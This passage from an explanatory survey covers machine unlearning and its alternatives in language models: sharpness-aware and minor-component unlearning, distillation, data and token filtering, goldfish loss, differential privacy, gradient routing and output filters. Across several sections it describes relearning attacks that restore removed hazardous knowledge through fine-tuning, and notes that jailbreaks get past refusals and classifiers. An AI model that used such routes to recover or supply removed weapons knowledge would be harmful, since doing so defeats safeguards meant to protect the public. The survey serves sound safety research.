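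The holes were difficult to repair. After gradient ascent with random answers, one model gave no harmful responses on the test. The researchers then trained it on the questions it had failed, using a KL term to bring its answers closer to the original model's. This fixed its answers to the nearby questions, but the share of harmful responses rose to 90%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions raised the share only to 10%, but a new search found many more failures. Adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning three times kept harmful responses at zero, but each search found new holes. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar damage in models that also process images.

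### Attempts at durable removal

Some researchers try to make unlearning harder to reverse by choosing a more stable set of weights. Sharpness-aware training, which Chongyu Fan and others applied to unlearning in 2025, minimises the worst loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \rho} L(\theta + \delta)$$

At each step, sharpness-aware training moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Suppose one set of weights has an unlearning loss of 0.1 that jumps to 2.0 after a small change, while another has a loss of 0.2 that rises only to 0.3. Ordinary training would select the first set because its loss is lower, but sharpness-aware training would select the second. Later fine-tuning would have to move that second set further to undo the unlearning.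 In Xiao and colleagues' tests, however, the benefit was inconsistent, and the method often weakened other abilities.

Xiao and colleagues propose a different explanation for why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which a model's internal activations vary across forget texts. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components. Relearning then reversed most of those changes, often more than 90%, but much less of the change along the minor components.

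Their simplified theory gives the share of the change that relearning reverses along component k after T steps:

$$\text{share reversed} \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here σₖ² is the variance along the component, and c is a constant. If relearning has reversed 99% of the change along a dominant component, it has reversed only about 4.5% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. Many texts share the dominant components, so training on almost any related text affects them.

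Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation and the dominant components before calculating the unlearning loss, so that unlearning acts mainly on the minor components. The table shows results with Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%. CIR, an earlier technique, removes dominant components from each gradient step. "MLP breaking" pushes the output of the MLP layers away from its original direction.

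| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Adding MCU to RMU made almost no difference. Most of the improvement came from MLP breaking and CIR together, and MCU added a further gain. The best combination kept accuracy fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing, and MMLU fell only from 65.1% to 64.7%. The increase from 20.2% to 37.2% without MCU slightly overstates the recovery, because the model started out choosing correct answers less often than guessing would, so part of the increase was just a return to guessing. The theory also implies that the protection depends on how much relearning an attacker does, although the researchers argue that minor components would be hard to restore even with unlimited steps.

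A more radical approach discards the original model's weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested what would happen if unlearning worked perfectly as judged by a model's outputs. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on text in both languages, until the two gave almost exactly the same output. When they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one. They got the same result when the skills to remove were multiplication and division.

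This finding shows a weakness in defining unlearning by a model's output. A model can match the retrained standard almost perfectly on the texts researchers test and still contain what it was supposed to forget.

By contrast, a network with random starting weights relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model after the researchers trained it to imitate that model. Imitating an unlearned model gave similar protection. This process, called distillation, helps because the new network receives only the old model's outputs. If those outputs contain no usable Korean, the new network cannot learn it from them. The quality of the unlearning therefore still matters. In arithmetic, distillation worked less well after RMU, which had left more of the unwanted skill and damaged more of the wanted one.

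Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α determines how much of the old model remains. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.20 plus 0.06 times a random number. The unlearned model then serves as the teacher while the damaged copy recovers its abilities. A larger α makes the removal more durable but requires more repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data, while filtering would require checking all of it.

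Even with a saving of 20% to 40%, pre-training would still be too expensive to repeat for every deletion request. The main language experiments used models with only 100 million weights, and half of the training text was in the language to be removed. Dangerous knowledge is a much smaller and less distinct part of real training data. But UNDO also made unlearning more durable on WMDP, which is closer to a realistic case. UNDO looks most practical for developers who already plan to distil a large model into a smaller one, since they can unlearn first at little extra cost.

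### Training after unlearning

Distillation after unlearning can make the removal last longer, but ordinary fine-tuning of the same weights can reverse the unlearning. Xiao and colleagues cite Fan's 2025 work as evidence that this can happen even when the new task is harmless and unrelated to the forgotten material. According to their account of dominant components, fine-tuning on almost any fluent text strengthens the general patterns that unlearning disturbed, which may make some of the hidden knowledge usable again. Fine-tuning on novels similarly brought back memorised books that post-training had suppressed.

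A developer who unlearns hazardous biology from a base model and then applies instruction tuning could therefore restore part of it by accident. Unlearning last avoids this problem but may damage the instruction following learned in earlier stages, as NPO did in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model. In either order, it makes sense to run the relearning tests and damage checks on the final version, after all tuning and compression.

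An unlearned model may be changed again after its release. Anyone can fine-tune a model with published weights, and some companies let customers fine-tune models whose weights stay private. Hu and colleagues note that such a service could be enough for a relearning attack, which uses fine-tuning to recover unlearned material. A customer might also recover some of it unintentionally while training the model on something else.

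## Keeping material out of the model or out of its answers

Unlearning is meant to remove something a model has already learned, but relearning tests suggest that it often fails. Developers can instead clean the training data, train in a way that limits what the model stores, or block unwanted answers from the finished model. If these measures worked well enough, few developers would need unlearning.

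### Cleaning the data

Developers remove repeated text before training to reduce memorisation. Exact copies are easy to find, but the same agency report may appear on hundreds of news sites with different headlines, advertisements and footers. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) say in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* that such near-copies and the size of web datasets make deduplication harder. Deduplication also leaves in a private address that appears on only one page, which a model can still memorise.

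A program can delete strings that look like phone numbers or email addresses. A sentence about somebody's illness has no fixed format, so a classifier or a person has to identify it by its meaning.

Filtering out a dangerous subject poses the same problem on a larger scale. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter to remove documents on biology related to biological weapons. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of the pre-training documents passed this check. In the two-stage version of the filter, a small classifier then examined the rest so that harmless ones could be kept. The researchers had fine-tuned this classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents.

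The researchers pre-trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter used only the keyword check and removed every document that failed it, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage and 9.4% in midtraining. A weaker version used the classifier in midtraining and removed 5.0% of documents there. Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

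Filtering had no visible effect on general abilities. To measure what the models knew about the dangerous subject, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP's biology questions, after removing those that other models could answer from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full test, which is a reason to be careful with WMDP scores in other studies. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions they did better than chance, and somewhat worse than models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that pushes the activations for unwanted text away from their original direction.

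The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the biology that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, over ten times more than models protected only after pre-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore any of the filtered knowledge.

Ten thousand steps is still not a large obstacle, since each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble getting good training text. WMDP's developers reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and those cover only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. The models in the study were weaker than others of their size and had not been instruction-tuned.

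The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. That would fit the earlier finding that some toxic training data can make detoxification easier.

### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents can take out too much or too little. GPT-2 learned some basic French from short quotations in English pages, and a filter that judges whole pages would probably have kept those pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In the stronger version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and left it out of the loss.

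Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, it predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Restoring normal performance took 13 times as much medical text after token filtering as after unlearning with RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, although the models, subjects and unlearning methods all differed.

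Rathi and Radford tested the objection that a filtered model may not know enough about a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse health questions but answer others. The token-filtered model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The researchers suggest that a token-filtered model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text to decide when to refuse. It was worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train it to refuse one and discuss the other.

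### Limiting what the model can store

Some methods keep the text but change how the model learns from it. Hans and colleagues propose the goldfish loss, which masks a fraction of the tokens, typically one in four, to leave them out of the loss, as instruction tuning does with prompts. The model never trains to predict these tokens, so it has to guess when it reaches one. A model that gives each token of a memorised 256-token passage a probability of 0.999 will reproduce the whole passage 77% of the time. If training left out a third of the tokens and the model can guess those with a probability of 0.95, the figure falls to 1.1%. For a 16-token passage, however, it falls only from 98% to 75%.

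The mask has to be the same each time a passage appears, or the model will eventually learn every token. A program therefore uses the 13 tokens before each token to determine whether to skip it. This works for a news article copied to many sites, because the text inside the article stays the same. It works less well for phone numbers, because if a number follows different words on different pages, the program will skip different digits and the model can learn them all.

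In an extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. The model memorised 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that the goldfish loss also reduced exact copying in models with 70 and 405 billion weights, to about the level measured on text they had not seen. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an 8-billion-weight model trained with the ordinary loss reproduced most test passages almost completely after seeing them 128 times. With the goldfish loss, its overlap scores stayed below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, adopted the method for pre-training.

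When training skips a quarter of the tokens, a model needs about a third more text to train on the same number. Otherwise, Hans and colleagues found little loss of quality. Their models still learned facts from the Wikipedia articles. This is good for most purposes, but it means the method cannot keep a dangerous subject out of a model.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record, A the training procedure, and S any set of possible models:

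$$P(A(D) \in S) \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, P(A(D') \in S) + \delta$$

Under differential privacy, if ε is 1 and δ is negligible, including a record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. To do this, the training program limits each example's effect on a gradient step and adds random noise. The guarantee weakens quickly when information is repeated. If ten pages contain the same address, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Hans and colleagues write that differential privacy can reduce quality and takes a lot of computing, especially for large models. Pre-training on non-sensitive text makes it more practical.

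### Knowledge in weights that can be deleted

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets a model learn unwanted material but controls where the model stores it. A mask on the gradients restricts which weights each example can change. After training, the developer deletes the weights reserved for the unwanted material.

Developers can filter out unwanted text that they have labeled, but labels are rarely complete. Cloud and colleagues found that gradient routing also affects related text without labels, an effect they call absorption. When they directed learning about the word "California" to one position in a model's activations, words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position.

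In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Articles labelled as biology changed only these reserved weights. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network.

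After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, it took 350 fine-tuning steps to restore normal performance on biology, compared with 50 after RMU. Strict filtering, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, resisted fine-tuning equally well, but this method preserved more knowledge of those related subjects. However, training with the new method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same quality on general text.

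In another test, they removed Spanish from a model with just 64 million weights, trained on stories in English and Spanish, but left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. From those 144 million unlabelled tokens, the model kept only as much as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, less than 1% as many.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a separate small module for each sensitive subject, so that a company can switch subjects on for approved users. If E₁ is the main MLP in a layer and the other Eᵢ are the modules, the layer's output is:

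$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Setting mᵢ to 0 switches a module off. The researchers trained four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, so one training run gives 16 possible combinations. In tests with models of up to 5 billion weights, the results were close to those of models trained separately on filtered data.

When half the training data had no labels, the model with modules removed was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. That 60% still represents substantial ability, although much of it comes from general language skills in small models. The gap grew with model size in the fully labelled tests. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether the separation survives instruction tuning or RLHF.

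### Refusals and output filters

Developers can also leave the knowledge in the model and train it to refuse certain requests, using the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation they use to train other behaviour. Rathi and Radford note that users can bypass refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts written for that purpose, or by fine-tuning the model.

A company that runs the model on its own servers can add classifiers that check prompts, answers or the model's internal activations. These classifiers also make attacks harder, but Rathi and Radford say that people have found easy jailbreaks for them too. To catch copied text, a program can compare the output with a compact index of the training data, though Hans and colleagues point out that this can miss copies with small changes.

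When someone asks a company to remove their address, the company can add it to a filter's blocklist the same day. However, the filter blocks the address only on that company's service.

### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

A user can still put the missing information in the prompt. According to Shilov and colleagues, Shumailov and others argued in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that this leaves models vulnerable even after developers remove the knowledge. A model that can reason about chemistry in general may be able to use a dangerous recipe that a user pastes in.

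O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and found that their filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at answering from a supplied abstract, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. The researchers add that someone who can search for the information may gain little from giving it to a model.

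A model that has unlearned personal or copyrighted material should usually still be able to use that material when it is supplied in a prompt. Someone whose records were removed may still want help with a letter that mentions them. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) tested six unlearning methods on TOFU's invented authors, giving the models the answer along with each question. On Gemma 2B, scores fell by 15.5% to 100%. After RMU, one response was just the syllable "den" repeated.

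Peng and colleagues largely fixed this by adding a KL term that keeps the model's answers close to the original ones when the prompt contains the facts. Across the three methods they modified, the average score rose from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1, and the amount the models revealed when asked directly changed only slightly. A developer removing weapons knowledge would presumably leave this term out.

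### Choosing a method

| Method | When it can meet a request | Main cost | Protection if the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before training | Sorting the data and losing some useful text | Strong, but new training can teach the subject |
| Goldfish loss | Before training | About a third more text if it skips one token in four | Good for long passages, weak for facts |
| Differential privacy | Before training | Lower quality and more computing | Limited influence for each record |
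| Deletable weights | After training, for subjects chosen beforehand | About 5% more computing in one test | Strong if the developer deletes them before release |
| Unlearning | After training | A short training run and possible damage | Often reversible by fine-tuning |
| Refusal training | After training | A short training run | Weak |
| Output filters | At any time | Extra checks on each request | None |

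Filtering the training data looks like a better choice than unlearning when a developer can identify a dangerous subject in advance. Requests to remove material are harder to handle after training. A hosted service can block the output immediately and leave the material out of its next model. If the weights are public, nobody can recall downloaded copies, so even perfect unlearning would help only with later releases. Unlearning is most useful when a developer discovers a problem between training and release, or has to change the weights of a hosted model because blocking its output is not enough.

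### What developers say they use

O'Brien and colleagues report that several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful content from pre-training data. They cite documents from 2025 by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, including the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. None of these documents explains precisely what the developer removed, how much, or how well the filter worked. In January 2026, Rathi and Radford wrote that most leading laboratories used at least basic filtering. They also cite OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that use classifiers to block dangerous requests.

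There is much less evidence that developers use unlearning. None of these papers names a widely deployed model that a developer has applied it to. Hans and colleagues, citing a 2023 report by Hays, mention that some commercial models have undergone editing or unlearning as a stopgap against lawsuits, but they do not name the models or describe the methods. Developers publish few details of their training, so some may use unlearning without saying so.
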